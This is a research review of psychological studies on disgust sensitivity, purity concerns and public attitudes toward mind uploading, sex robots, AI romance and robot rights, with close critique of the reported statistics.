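This is a problem for the idea that people object to a breach of the boundary between human and machine. An android looks more human than a desktop computer does, and a chimpanzee is not a machine, so at least the chimpanzee should have produced a different reaction. A defender could reply that the chimpanzee case breaches another boundary, between human and animal, or that people care about the boundary between a mind and its own body. The second reply would allow category violation to explain objections to mind upload, but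 would make it less relevant to robots, because a robot's mind was never in a human body.

The experiment was also small. With about 40 people in each group, it could reliably detect only fairly large differences between any two groups, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. More importantly, the researchers compared only average approval. Category violation predicts that the destination would change the gap in approval between people with high and low purity scores, but they do not report whether it did.

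Half the participants in Study 2 read a description of how the scientist felt after the transfer, which was meant to make it obvious that he was still alive. This did not change approval. If people had condemned the upload because they thought nobody would be left to feel anything, the description should have softened their judgment, provided they believed it. The researchers did not report whether the description changed the purity gap, and did not ask participants whether they thought the upload could feel.

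### Disgust as a trait and disgust at the upload

Sexual disgust predicted condemnation, but participants on average did not find the upload very disgusting. Laakasuo and colleagues asked them to rate how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions felt, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very), and the average ratings were between 2.7 and 2.9.

The average disgust ratings can hide a minority who felt strongly. The standard deviations were 1.7 and 1.8, so some people must have given fairly high ratings. If those people also scored high on sexual disgust and made the harshest judgments, disgust at the upload could still explain why the trait predicts condemnation. The paper doesn't report the two correlations needed to check this, which are those of the disgust rating with sexual disgust and with condemnation.

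The researchers changed the needle to a capsule because, in Rozin's theory, breaches of the body's surface trigger disgust. Disgust ratings were similar for both versions, so they infer that the needle did not cause the earlier results. The comparison is weak because Americans online read about the needle, while Finns in a library read about the capsule. The capsule version also doesn't leave the body intact, since the swallowed machines go on to replace the whole brain.

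Sexual disgust predicted condemnation even though the story has no sex in it. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people condemn treating a mind as an object. Some items on the sexual disgust subscale describe being treated as an object, such as learning that someone you dislike has sexual fantasies about you. This explanation is a guess, and none of the studies measured whether participants thought the scientist had treated his mind that way. It is at least as plausible that sexual disgust indicates a generally traditional outlook.

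The 2018 paper also counts purity as an indirect measure of disgust, so it treats both links as evidence that disgust is involved. Using purity this way is disputed. According to Gray and colleagues, psychologists largely agree that people describe some wrongs in the language of disgust and sometimes feel disgust at them, but not that disgust has a special connection to purity. If there is no such connection, only the link with the sexual disgust subscale is evidence that disgust is involved.

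### Science fiction

People who like science fiction approved of the upload more in all four studies. In the Finnish studies, interest in science fiction predicted approval about as well as purity predicted condemnation. In Study 2, approval was 0.29 higher for each extra point of interest in science fiction and 0.27 lower for each extra point of purity. In the American pilot, purity was clearly the stronger predictor.

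The result fits an explanation based on unfamiliarity. Someone meeting the idea for the first time may find Henry's plan more alarming than someone who has watched a dozen films about uploaded minds. The result also fits an explanation based on category violation, if familiarity makes people hold the boundary less firmly. But the questionnaire measures enthusiasm as well as exposure, with items such as "I think science fiction is an interesting topic". People who already like the thought of leaving their bodies may enjoy science fiction for that reason.

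Purity concerns still predicted condemnation of mind upload among people with equal interest in science fiction, so unfamiliarity, at least as measured by this questionnaire, does not fully explain the condemnation. A sharper test would check whether purity concerns predict condemnation less strongly among science fiction fans. If the link were just as strong among people who had thought about mind upload for years, their objection would be hard to dismiss as a reaction to something strange.

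### A larger sample, and a link with manipulativeness

In 2021, Laakasuo and colleagues repeated the sexual disgust test with 1,007 native English speakers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. This time they registered their predictions before collecting the data. As they had predicted, people more sensitive to sexual disgust tended to approve less of mind upload, with a correlation of −0.32. This is the most reliable single result on disgust and mind upload, though the two measures share only about 10 per cent of their variation.

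Pathogen disgust correlated only weakly with approval (−.08). It correlated at .40 with the other disgust score, which correlated at −.32 with approval. This overlap alone would predict a correlation of about .40 × −.32 = −.13 between pathogen disgust and approval, so the observed −.08 is not evidence that pathogen disgust has any influence of its own.

Conservatives also disapproved more, and sexual disgust still predicted disapproval in a model that included political orientation. The study had no questionnaires on purity or science fiction, and its model did not include gender or religiosity, so several common causes of sexual disgust and disapproval remain possible.

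The study mainly tested whether callous people are drawn to mind upload, as some AI safety researchers had worried. The registered prediction about psychopathy largely failed, since its link with approval of mind upload was weak and disappeared in a simpler model. In a follow-up analysis, Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others out of calculated self-interest, correlated with approval at .18, but this result was not predicted and needs confirmation. Approval also correlated at .26 with willingness to harm one person to save several in moral dilemmas.

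These findings make approval harder to interpret. A manipulative person might approve because Henry gains power, or might just not mind that he skipped the permits, and neither attitude implies concern for digital minds. A person who sees uploads as useful tools could approve of making them while opposing any rights for them.

### Souls and the afterlife

The same 1,007 people had also answered questions about death and the meaning of their lives. Laakasuo, Sundvall, Francis and colleagues (2023) analysed these answers in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* The analyses were exploratory, and they do not count as a further replication because the participants were the same.

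The 298 people who thought that the self ends with the body gave the upload an average approval of 4.58 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among the 369 who were unsure and 3.91 among the 340 who believed in some kind of survival after death. The intervals around these averages do not overlap, but all three averages are close to the midpoint of 4. Even believers in an afterlife were divided about the upload and showed no general revulsion.

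People who felt that their lives mattered in the wider universe also approved less of mind uploading, with a correlation of −.19. The slope was steepest among those unsure about an afterlife, but the intervals for the three groups overlap too much to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

People who believe that a mind can outlive its body approved of mind upload least, though that belief might be expected to make it easier to accept. One possible reason is that they have no use for a technological afterlife. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* says this isn't enough to explain moral disapproval, since people who don't need glasses don't condemn those who wear them. The researchers think believers more likely see the upload as suicide, or as taking a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Either view would be a moral objection to what Henry did, and neither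 requires disgust or any belief about whether machines can feel.

Religious belief could also cause both high sexual disgust and disapproval of mind uploading. The existing data could be used to examine this, because the same people answered the questions on disgust and on the afterlife, but neither paper includes both measures in one model.

### Evidence from another research group

Almost all of this research comes from Helsinki. Thornton, Lang and colleagues reviewed the field in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024) and listed only two published studies of public attitudes to mind upload, the Helsinki papers of 2018 and 2021. They report, without giving figures, that their own 2020 online survey of 82 people replicated the link between interest in science fiction and approval of mind upload. They report no measure of disgust sensitivity or sanctity concerns, so their work does not independently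 check how either relates to approval.

In their later study, they asked participants whether they would upload themselves, rather than whether a scientist had acted rightly. They built a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters through clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*, and 128 people spent an average of 71 minutes on it. Afterwards, 38 per cent said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter in the 2020 survey. The increase may reflect the website or the different sample, and the study had no control group to separate the two.

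Thornton and colleagues also asked participants to rank their three biggest worries from a list. The top choice scored three points, the second two and the third one. Mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points, ahead of the fear that life would lose its meaning, with 71. Conflict with religious or spiritual beliefs received 64 and conflict with natural laws 57. The list did not include disgust, so its absence from the results is not evidence that participants felt none. Anyone who worries that an upload could be tortured assumes that it could suffer, so at least some unease about mind upload comes from people who attribute feeling to the machine.

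### From condemning an upload to denying rights

The story ends when Henry wakes up, and the Helsinki studies did not ask participants about his rights after that point, such as whether deleting him would be murder, whether he still owns his house, or whether someone may copy him without his consent. A participant who thinks Henry should never have uploaded his mind could still believe that he is a person and that nobody may switch him off. People often judge how someone came to exist separately from how others should treat them. For instance, many people oppose human cloning, but few would deny a cloned child the right to go to school.

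Fear of abuse could even lead someone to oppose uploading but support rights for uploads. Surveys on AI suggest that some people hold similar combinations of views. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) found that 69 per cent of Americans in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI, while 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. These figures total 107 per cent, so at least 7 per cent supported both if the same people answered both questions.

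The mind upload studies show that sanctity concerns and sexual disgust can predict opposition to a technology that moves human life into a machine. It is therefore reasonable to look for a similar link with robot rights, though its size and even its direction could differ. Asking participants what Henry is owed after the transfer would give more relevant evidence, but his case would still differ from a robot's. People may feel bound to go on treating Henry as a man because he had a name and a career before he was software, a past that a factory-built robot lacks.

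## Vignette studies of sex and romance with machines

In the mind upload studies, sexual disgust predicted condemnation even though the story contained no sex. Results from stories about sex with robots are harder to interpret, because people who condemn the act may object to the machine or to the sex. Two experiments by Koverola and colleagues help separate these objections. Each participant read about a client who paid either a robot or a human for sex, in otherwise identical stories. People with higher purity and sexual disgust scores condemned the client more, whether the client paid a robot or a human.

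Romance with chatbots is already more common than sex with robots, and researchers published a good deal about it in 2025 and 2026. Most of that work describes stigma, shame and public argument. A search found no study from those years that measured disgust sensitivity or sanctity concerns and related them to judgments of AI romance.

### The brothel story

Each participant read one version of a story set in 2035. The researchers randomly varied whether the sex worker was human or robot and whether the client was married or single. In the story, a man on a work trip is bored in the evenings and wanders into the red-light district of a European city, where sex work is legal and tightly regulated. Depending on the version, a sign at one brothel says either that all its workers are real women or that nobody can tell its robots from real women. He checks that the place is hygienic and pays in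 cash, and the story ends before any sex.

In the story, humanlike robots in 2035 still lack any consciousness or self-awareness. Participants who accepted this had no reason to think the robot could suffer, so concern for the robot is an unlikely motive for condemning its client. Differences in how much of a mind participants attributed to the robot should also have had little effect on their judgments.

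The first experiment, a pilot, had 172 participants in a public library in central Helsinki. They filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two others, on science fiction and on casual sex, before they read the story. Afterwards they answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. Thirteen items measured condemnation of the client's actions, ten measured condemnation of buying sex in general, and nine measured condemnation of the client's character, for example whether he was selfish. The second experiment had 260 participants in a university library. It added versions with a female client, and participants also completed the Three-Domain Disgust Scale.

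Participants rated the client's actions on thirteen items, including whether they were disgusting. The average rating on this item in the pilot was 3.09, below the midpoint of 4. It tracked the overall score almost as closely (loading .84) as the item on whether the visit was wrong (.85). People who called the visit wrong therefore tended to call it disgusting too, and the total score cannot separate moral judgment from disgust.

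### Milder judgments of clients who chose a robot

Participants condemned clients of robots less than clients of humans. In the second experiment, the difference for a married client was 0.87 points on the scale for the client's actions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 1.41), 1.07 on the scale for buying sex and 0.84 on the scale for character.

Koverola and colleagues present the difference between human and robot workers as a general result, but it comes mostly from the married clients. Their model includes an interaction term, which measures how much this difference depends on whether the client is married. For actions the term was −0.62, so the difference was 0.87 points for married clients and 0.87 − 0.62 = 0.25 points for single ones. The same subtraction gives single-client differences of 0.34 points for buying sex and 0.14 for character. The published intervals imply margins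 of error of about half a point for the first two single-client figures and a little less for the third, so chance could explain all three. In the pilot, the differences for actions were 0.78 points for married clients and 0.18 for single ones.

The likely reason is adultery. On the scale for actions, married clients of robots scored about 3.1 and single clients of humans about 2.7, so many participants seem to have cared more about whether the client was married than about whether the client paid a robot or a human. Koverola and colleagues think that many people regard sex with a robot as a lesser form of cheating, or not as cheating at all.

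These averages don't fit the category-violation explanation. If participants thought that sex between a human and a machine crossed a fixed boundary, they should have judged a client who chose a robot more harshly than one who chose a human, at least when there was no spouse to betray, but they did not. The averages don't fit perceived harm especially well either. Nobody can traffic or coerce a robot without feelings, so participants had reason to be more lenient towards any client who chose one, yet they were only slightly more lenient towards single clients who did.

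### What the trait scores predicted

The table gives the increase in condemnation for each extra point on the trait, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trait and experiment | Client's actions | Buying sex | Client's character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity, pilot (172) | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.43) | 0.34 (0.16 to 0.52) | No link found |
| Purity, second experiment (260) | 0.51 (0.33 to 0.69) | 0.47 (0.29 to 0.65) | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.47) |
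| Sexual disgust, second experiment (260) | 0.53 (0.40 to 0.66) | 0.54 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) |

These links are strong. Two people who differ by two points on sexual disgust should differ by 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 points in how much they condemn the client's actions. That is more than the difference in condemnation between a married client who visits a human worker and one who visits a robot. In the Finnish mind upload studies, each point of sexual disgust went with only 0.17 to 0.20 points less approval. The association was nearly three times as strong for the brothel as for mind upload, as one would expect if sexual disgust mainly reflects how people feel about sex.

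Care scores also predicted condemnation in the pilot, with coefficients of 0.43 for actions and 0.37 for buying sex, both larger than those for purity. In the second experiment, purity was the only moral foundation that predicted any outcome. In the mind upload studies, too, care was a predictor in only some samples, while purity was a consistent one.

Gender may explain part of the link between sexual disgust and condemnation, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Women condemned the client's actions 0.51 points more than men did, and they usually score much higher on sexual disgust. In Tybur and colleagues' sample, that gap was 1.84 points. If the gap in Helsinki was similar and gender alone explained the link, each extra point of sexual disgust would go with at most 0.51 ÷ 1.84 = 0.28 points more condemnation, about half the actual figure.

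Neither experiment's models included religiosity, which is a more serious gap. The researchers also entered purity and sexual disgust in separate models, so the published results don't show whether each predicts condemnation after controlling for the other.

### Did the machine make the traits matter more?

If sex with a robot is a category violation, the gap in condemnation between people who score high and low on purity should be wider when the worker is a robot. The pilot provided weak evidence of this. For condemnation of buying sex, the coefficient for purity was 0.64 among people who read about a robot, and the interaction between purity and the type of worker was 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.63, p = .07). If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about 7 per cent of the time.

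Koverola and colleagues looked for such interactions again in the larger experiment and found none for purity or sexual disgust, but they don't report the estimates. Judging by the pilot's interval and the two sample sizes, the larger experiment could estimate the interaction for purity only to within about 0.27 points either way, so a modest extra objection to robots remains possible.

The results for casual sex are consistent with those of the second experiment. Participants with more relaxed views and more casual experience condemned the client less in every version, robot or human. Koverola and colleagues report no model that includes both this score and sexual disgust, so we can't tell whether sexual disgust predicts condemnation beyond a person's general attitude to sex.

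The paper's subtitle highlights a different finding, that pathogen disgust is associated with sex between humans but not with sex with androids. The association appeared only when the client was married and the worker was human. In that version, each extra point of pathogen disgust went with 0.48 points more condemnation of buying sex (0.10 to 0.87) and 0.30 points more condemnation of the client's character (0.02 to 0.59). The paper labels the first figure as condemnation of the client's actions, but the surrounding text indicates that it refers to buying sex.

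Koverola and colleagues suggest that people associate sex work with disease and robots with cleanliness. They admit that this doesn't explain why single clients weren't judged as harshly, and they speculate that a married couple's bond has its own purity to protect. A simpler possibility is that a married client could pass an infection to a spouse.

The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. The researchers tested three disgust subscales against three kinds of condemnation, and each model allowed the subscale to interact with the worker, the client's marital status, and the combination of both. That makes 27 interactions, of which an average of 1.35 (27 × 0.05) would be expected to be significant by chance. Only one of the two interactions they highlight passed the usual 0.05 threshold.

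### The sexual conservatism account

One explanation for why easily disgusted people condemn the client of a brothel comes from research on prejudice. Psychologists had known for some years that disgust-sensitive people tend to have more negative views of gay men and lesbians. Some attributed this to status, arguing that disgust sharpens the line between one's own group and outsiders and strengthens support for hierarchy. Crawford, Inbar and Maloney (2014) tested a rival explanation in *Disgust sensitivity selectively predicts attitudes toward groups that threaten (or uphold) traditional sexual morality*. Their "sexual conservatism account" holds that disgust-sensitive people have more traditional views about sex in general, and so dislike any group that seems to threaten those views and like any group that defends them.

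Researchers asked 236 Americans to complete the Disgust Scale–Revised and then rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt towards 18 groups. Five groups threatened traditional sexual morality, among them sexually active young people, pro-choice activists and feminists. Four upheld it, including Evangelical Christians and young people who wait until marriage. Five more had political aims unrelated to sex, such as campaigners for and against gun control. The researchers left the last four (liberals, conservatives, Democrats and Republicans) out of the main analysis because those labels are too broad.

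For each extra point of disgust sensitivity on a seven-point scale, participants felt 3.57 points cooler towards the threatening groups and 3.65 points warmer towards the upholding ones. Disgust sensitivity had no statistically significant association with feelings towards the unrelated groups. Nearly all of the association came from the subscale about catching something from other people, which includes items such as accidentally sipping from an acquaintance's glass.

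The evidence that disgust sensitivity is selective is weaker than the title suggests. The coefficient for unrelated left-wing groups was −2.67, close to the −3.57 for sexually threatening groups, and its interval includes both zero and −3.57. Overall disgust sensitivity also correlated more strongly with coolness towards Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against economic inequality (−.22), than towards feminists (−.08). But the contamination subscale separates the groups better, with correlations of −.30 for the threatening groups and −.14 for the unrelated left-wing ones. And when Crawford and colleagues replaced their own sorting with participants' ratings of how much each group threatened sexual morality, disgust-sensitive people felt cooler towards the groups rated as more threatening.

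The two accounts lead to different predictions about robots. If disgust sensitivity works by strengthening hierarchy, easily disgusted people should object to robot voters and jurors as well as to robot brothels, because a machine is about as low in status as an outsider can be. If it works through views about sex, they should condemn the brothels and have no particular opinion about the jurors. Crawford and colleagues favour the second account because feminists and pro-choice activists are not obviously low in status, though they accept that both processes could operate.

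Their results and those of the Helsinki experiments also differ on which kind of disgust matters. Contamination disgust accounted for the American result, whereas in Helsinki sexual disgust was a strong predictor and pathogen disgust predicted almost nothing. The older scale, used in the American study, has no subscale for sexual disgust. Since the two kinds overlap, its contamination items may have picked up some of what the newer scale's sexual disgust subscale measures directly. Nobody has given both scales to the same people and asked them about robots.

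Dolan (2025) reports in *Disgust sensitivity is linked to a sexual double standard, study finds* that disgust sensitivity can affect judgments of sexually expressive men and women differently. This may complicate the explanation based on a general objection to loose sexual morals, which should apply equally to both. Koverola and colleagues found that participants condemned female clients' characters 0.30 points more than male clients', but did not report whether sexual disgust predicted harsher judgments of the women.

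### Sex toys, robots and people

If views about sex explain most of the condemnation, it matters what kind of sex people think robot sex is. Koverola and colleagues infer that people see it as closer to sex with another person than to masturbation, because the usual predictors of attitudes to sex between humans predicted attitudes to robot sex in the same way. *The Attitudes of Therapists and Physicians on the Use of Sex Robots* describes an earlier American survey that suggests the opposite. The 100 internet users whom Scheutz and Arnold questioned in 2016 thought sex with a robot was more like masturbating or using a vibrator than like sex with a human.

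The two findings differ in date and method. Scheutz and Arnold asked the question directly, while Koverola and colleagues inferred an answer from correlations. The robot in Helsinki was also indistinguishable from a person and worked in a brothel, where a human would ordinarily have the job. Koverola and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to robots that don't look human or to companion robots kept at home.

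Approval also depends on what the robots are used for. The American respondents approved of robots as an alternative to prostitution and for people with disabilities, but rejected child sex robots. In a German survey of 203 internet users, 82.3 per cent supported the use of sex robots, particularly for people with physical disabilities. Women are consistently less keen than men, and *Friends, Lovers or Nothing* found this difference for robots generally, but especially for sex robots.

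*Researchers find reverse sexual double standard in sextech use* (Dolan, 2025) describes the most relevant recent study, in which Williams, Petruzzello and O'Sullivan asked 371 adults to rate how disgusting they found a man or a woman who used a sex toy, an erotic chatbot or a sex robot. Participants found robots most disgusting, followed by chatbots and then sex toys, but average ratings stayed around or below the middle of the seven-point scale. Both men and women found male users more disgusting than female users, and the gap was widest for sex toys. The small difference in Helsinki was in the opposite direction.

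Category violation could explain why people feel more disgust at more humanlike technology, but it also predicts that they will mind the in-between case most, so a sex robot should seem worse than both a vibrator and a human. In these two studies, the robot falls in the middle. Americans and others on Prolific found it more disgusting than a toy, and Finns condemned a robot's client no more than a human's. Perhaps people react more strongly the more an act resembles sex with someone outside a relationship. The comparison is rough, since one study asked about disgust and the other mostly about wrongdoing, and buying sex from a human can harm the person who sells it.

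Williams and colleagues did not measure disgust sensitivity, so their result can't show whether easily disgusted people were more likely to recoil from robots. They also did not ask whether the disgust was about hygiene, sex or morals.

### How people judge romance with chatbots

A chatbot has no body, so it lacks part of what makes a sex robot objectionable to someone with high sexual disgust. Surveys often don't distinguish between the two. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable* (2025) is an exception. Participants rated 100 uses of AI for unnaturalness, among other things, and the list had separate items for romance with a robot, romance with a voice or text system, and sex with a robot.

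A media company in Tokyo commissioned YouGov to ask 9,912 people in six economies about "AI intimacy companions", a category that ran from chatbots to sex dolls. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 thought such companions would make people happier through emotional support within ten years, compared with about a quarter of those aged 55 and over. When asked about dolls alone, 17 per cent of all respondents said they would consider using one and 59 per cent said they would not.

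Half of Indonesians expected AI companions to improve connection and sexual wellness, compared with 20 per cent of Americans, 15 per cent of Germans and 9 per cent of Britons. Indonesia is far more religious than Britain or Germany, so if religious belief were the main source of opposition, the order should be roughly reversed. But averages for whole countries can hide the opposite pattern among individuals, and devout Indonesians may well have been the sceptical half. The question also asked for a prediction, and someone can expect AI companions to make people happier and still think using them is sinful.

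Unwillingness to have an AI partner is equally poor evidence of moral condemnation. In Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), 92 per cent of 1,000 adults said they were unlikely to consider one. Many people would never date a smoker but don't think smokers' partners are doing anything wrong.

Public comments reveal more about people's reasons. Shekhar and Mabaso (2026), in *Can't help falling in love… with a bot*, analysed 8,757 YouTube comments on an Australian news report about people in love with AI companions. A word-matching program found terms associated with disgust in 24.9 per cent of comments, compared with 43.8 per cent for trust, 36.3 per cent for joy and 35.7 per cent for fear. The disgust terms do not necessarily express disgust at chatbots, because many commenters defended AI companions by describing how abusive or unfaithful their human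 partners had been, and such descriptions contain many unpleasant words.

Another program sorted the comments into nine clusters by vocabulary. One cluster, with 11.6 per cent of the comments, featured words such as "God", "Jesus" and "Christ". It also included "need help" and "scary", so the true share of religious comments is probably lower. These commenters may have been expressing a sanctity concern, but a word count can't establish that. The same video included the story of a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot, which gave viewers a reason for alarm unrelated to purity.

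The academic debate also centers mainly on harm. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Shank, Koike and Loughnan (2025) describe AIs as invasive suitors, malicious advisers and tools that let people exploit others. Commenters on the Australian report worried that companions agree with everything users say, and that companies collect users' secrets and profit from them.

### Stigma as the users describe it

In interviews, people who have AI partners describe how this disapproval affects them. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had read comments saying that people turn to AI because nobody loves them, and began to wonder whether what she was doing was all right. Another said that the worst part was not being able to tell anyone. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), users hid their relationships from friends and family so that nobody would call them "delusional" or emotionally deficient.

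These insults express contempt or pity, and it isn't clear that they stem from disgust. Calling someone deluded implies that they are mistaken about what the machine is. If that is the main complaint, disapproval of chatbot romance has more to do with mind attribution than with a feeling that the relationship is unclean. The interviews are limited because users report what they think others believe, and people who feel disgusted may not say so to a friend.

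Several users in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) shared these doubts and asked themselves whether it was ethical to have a human partner and an AI partner at once. As with the married client, the worry is about loyalty to another human.

In *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), an interview study of human–AI romance, several participants who had rejected the idea of a relationship with an AI said they would be open to one if they did not know that the partner was an AI. This small result is suggestive because the partner would say and do the same things in either case, so the participants' objection depends on knowing what it is. They might object to the category, or they might equally assume that a partner has feelings until they learn it is an AI. Their answers do not distinguish between these explanations.

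Objections may also have little to do with romance. According to the research summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), people's moral attitudes to romantic companions correlate with their attitudes to AI art and legal tools.

### Disapproving of a relationship and denying the machine any claims

None of this research measures opposition to robot rights, and a person can disapprove of sex or romance with machines without opposing rights for them, or the reverse. The commenter who tells a user that her AI husband does not exist holds both views, thinking that the relationship is foolish and that there is nobody to have rights. Someone else might welcome AI romance but believe they owe the machine nothing. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, were generally positive about AI's potential but ambivalent about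 its moral and political status. Some users worried about mistreating chatbots because the habit might carry over to humans.

Someone else might condemn the relationship because they take the machine's claims seriously. If a companion could feel, designing it never to refuse its user would make it something close to a slave. The robots in the Helsinki story are explicitly not conscious, so this objection does not apply to them. A version in which the robots could feel would show whether people with high purity scores condemn the client for the robot's sake or, as before, only for paying for sex.

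## Surveys and video studies of support for robot rights

Researchers who survey people about robot rights have seldom measured disgust sensitivity or sanctity concerns. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 201 people the purity items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and asked them whether society should have laws to protect robots. These data could be used to test directly whether sanctity concerns predict opposition to such laws, but Yang and colleagues merged the purity scores with those for loyalty and authority and don't report how purity alone relates to the answers about laws. They did not measure disgust sensitivity.

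Other surveys give indirect evidence. They cover which rights people would grant robots, who is most opposed and what reasons people give. A few of their questions come close to asking whether robots breach a boundary.

### Which rights people would grant

De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, asked 439 people in the United States, Europe and Asia for their views on 20 possible rights for robots. They took most of these from human rights treaties, company law and a draft declaration on animal rights, and reworded them to suit machines. For example, the right to food became a right to energy, and the right to health became a right to updates and maintenance.

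Factor analysis sorted nearly all the rights into two groups. Thirteen were sociopolitical, such as voting, owning property, earning fair wages and not being permanently terminated. Six mostly concerned what a robot needs to work, such as energy and updates. About 80 per cent of respondents agreed that robots should have energy and updates, process the data they collect and not suffer abuse, but respondents were less willing to grant the sociopolitical rights.

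Respondents' views on a robot's right to protection from abuse grouped statistically with their views on rights to energy and updates, rather than with their views on protection from termination. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of abuse as damage to somebody's property. If so, part of the apparent support for protecting robots reflects concern for their owners.

Respondents also rated 21 reasons for granting rights. The largest group, 245 people, expected future robots to think but doubted that they would feel. Within this group, willingness to grant sociopolitical rights was .44 standard deviations higher for each extra standard deviation of emotional capacity people expected robots to have (β = .44). No other belief or reason added to the prediction. This fits the mind-attribution explanation, although people might doubt that robots will feel because they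 already oppose rights for them.

The answers of a smaller group of 93 people are harder to explain this way. They doubted that robots would ever think or feel much, and they tended to oppose rights. They also found the reasons for rights unconvincing, even though they were told in each question to suppose that robots had the relevant ability. If they accepted that supposition, their doubts about robot minds can't fully explain their answers. De Graaf and colleagues admit, however, that participants may have understood these hypothetical questions differently. Some may have answered with the robots they actually expect in mind.

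All 21 reasons offered to respondents favoured rights. A respondent who thought that a robot voter would degrade humanity could reject them but could not state that objection.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which began in 2021, includes many questions about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, so doubts about whether machines can feel should affect the answers less. In these surveys, 71 per cent of Americans agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, but only 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. Respondents who accepted the premise of sentience but did not support legal rights may have feared for humans, seen rights as belonging to humans alone, or thought that decent treatment doesn't require a law.

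*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared the answers of 1,169 adults in spring 2023 with responses collected in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Only nine of 93 measures had changed significantly, including how threatened people felt by AI, which had risen. Support for protecting the welfare of sentient AIs had fallen slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. In the 2021 data, people who were more cautious about developing AI also tended to care less about future sentient AIs.

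Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, published in February 2026, included both a nationally representative sample and a sample from Prolific. The Prolific users were more liberal, better educated and more experienced with AI, but they expressed less moral concern for it, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. Yang and colleagues recruited on Prolific, as have many others in this field. Something other than politics or education evidently makes Prolific users less sympathetic to AI, and it could also affect how strongly a trait predicts their views, although a lower average doesn't by itself change that.

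### What predicts the exclusion of AIs from moral concern

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, tested an unusually wide range of psychological predictors. They surveyed 300 Americans on Prolific in 2021 and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. Participants read that the questions covered robots, computer programs that solve problems and virtual copies of human brains.

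One outcome was moral exclusion, measured by how strongly participants rejected statements such as one saying that fairness applies to artificial beings too. The average was 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the typical participant leaned towards excluding artificial beings. Other outcomes included support for policies such as a ban on cruelty to fully autonomous robots, willingness to campaign for AI rights, and how much participants expected future AIs to think and feel.

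The table gives β for two of these outcomes. A positive number in the middle column means that people who scored higher on the predictor were more inclined to exclude AIs.

| Predictor | Moral exclusion of AIs | Mind attributed to future AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Substratism | .48 | −.30 |
| Techno-animism | −.38 | .28 |
| Identifying as a science fiction fan | −.36 | .30 |
| Positive emotions towards AIs | −.29 | .19 |
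| Conservative politics | .17 | −.01 |
| Feeling that humans and AIs are connected | −.15 | .18 |
| Fear for jobs, resources or safety | .06 | −.10 |
| Negative emotions towards AIs | −.05 | −.01 |
| Social dominance orientation | .02 | −.10 |
| Threat to human identity | .01 | .13 |

The top four predictors also stood out for most of the other outcomes. The full model explained 70 per cent of the variation in moral exclusion, 66 per cent in willingness to campaign and 63 per cent in support for protective policies. These figures are very high for a survey of attitudes.

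The successful predictors probably worked because they are close in content to what they predict. Pauketat and Anthis measured substratism with six statements, such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". Agreeing with that statement is nearly the same as endorsing moral exclusion. The positive emotions included respect and compassion, and a person who feels compassion for AIs presumably thinks they have interests worth caring about. General personality traits, such as openness to experience, predicted little.

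Science fiction fandom is a more interesting predictor because people can enjoy *Star Wars* without favouring robot rights. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that fans may come to identify with artificial characters or get used to taking their point of view. As in the mind upload studies, the effect could also be reversed, with support for robot rights leading people to become fans.

The coefficients can't be ranked fairly because Pauketat and Anthis added the predictors in stages, and each coefficient controls only for predictors added at the same stage or earlier. The coefficient for science fiction fandom doesn't control for substratism, which they added later, and would probably shrink if it did. Substratism was the strongest predictor of exclusion even after controlling for science fiction fandom and techno-animism.

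The survey measured disgust only as a feeling towards AIs, not as a trait. Participants rated how much disgust, contempt, anger, horror, fear and anxiety they felt, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. This average did not predict moral exclusion, but it is weak evidence about disgust, which makes up only a sixth of the score. Someone can fear AI because they think it has a powerful mind of its own, and that belief might make them more willing to grant it moral standing. Including fear in the average could therefore hide a link between disgust and exclusion.

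Some of the possible common causes were also poor predictors. Religious and non-religious participants hardly differed in moral exclusion. The link with conservative politics was small and just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Social dominance orientation, which is related to purity scores, predicted nothing here. Age is a better candidate. Support for protective policies averaged 2.68 on a five-point scale among the 81 people aged 25 or under and 1.81 among those aged 58 and over, though the oldest group had only 22 people.

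### Substratism, vague boundaries and threats to human identity

Substratism resembles category violation in that someone who gives a being less weight because it is made of silicon treats the line between biological and artificial as morally important. But people can agree that artificial beings count for less without caring what they are made of. They may assume that artificial beings feel less, or they may put humans above everything else, including animals and plants. Agreement also doesn't imply that they feel a robot in the wrong role is a violation.

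In the table, people high in substratism also expected future AIs to think and feel less, which gives some reason to suspect that mind attribution is involved. Pauketat and Anthis treated mind attribution as an outcome and did not control for it when they predicted moral exclusion. Their data are public, so other researchers could check whether substratism still predicts exclusion among people who attribute the same amount of feeling to AIs. If it did, that would be much better evidence that people object to AIs as a category. Researchers could also improve the questionnaire by including this comparison in an item, for instance by asking whether a machine that suffered exactly as much as a human would still matter less morally.

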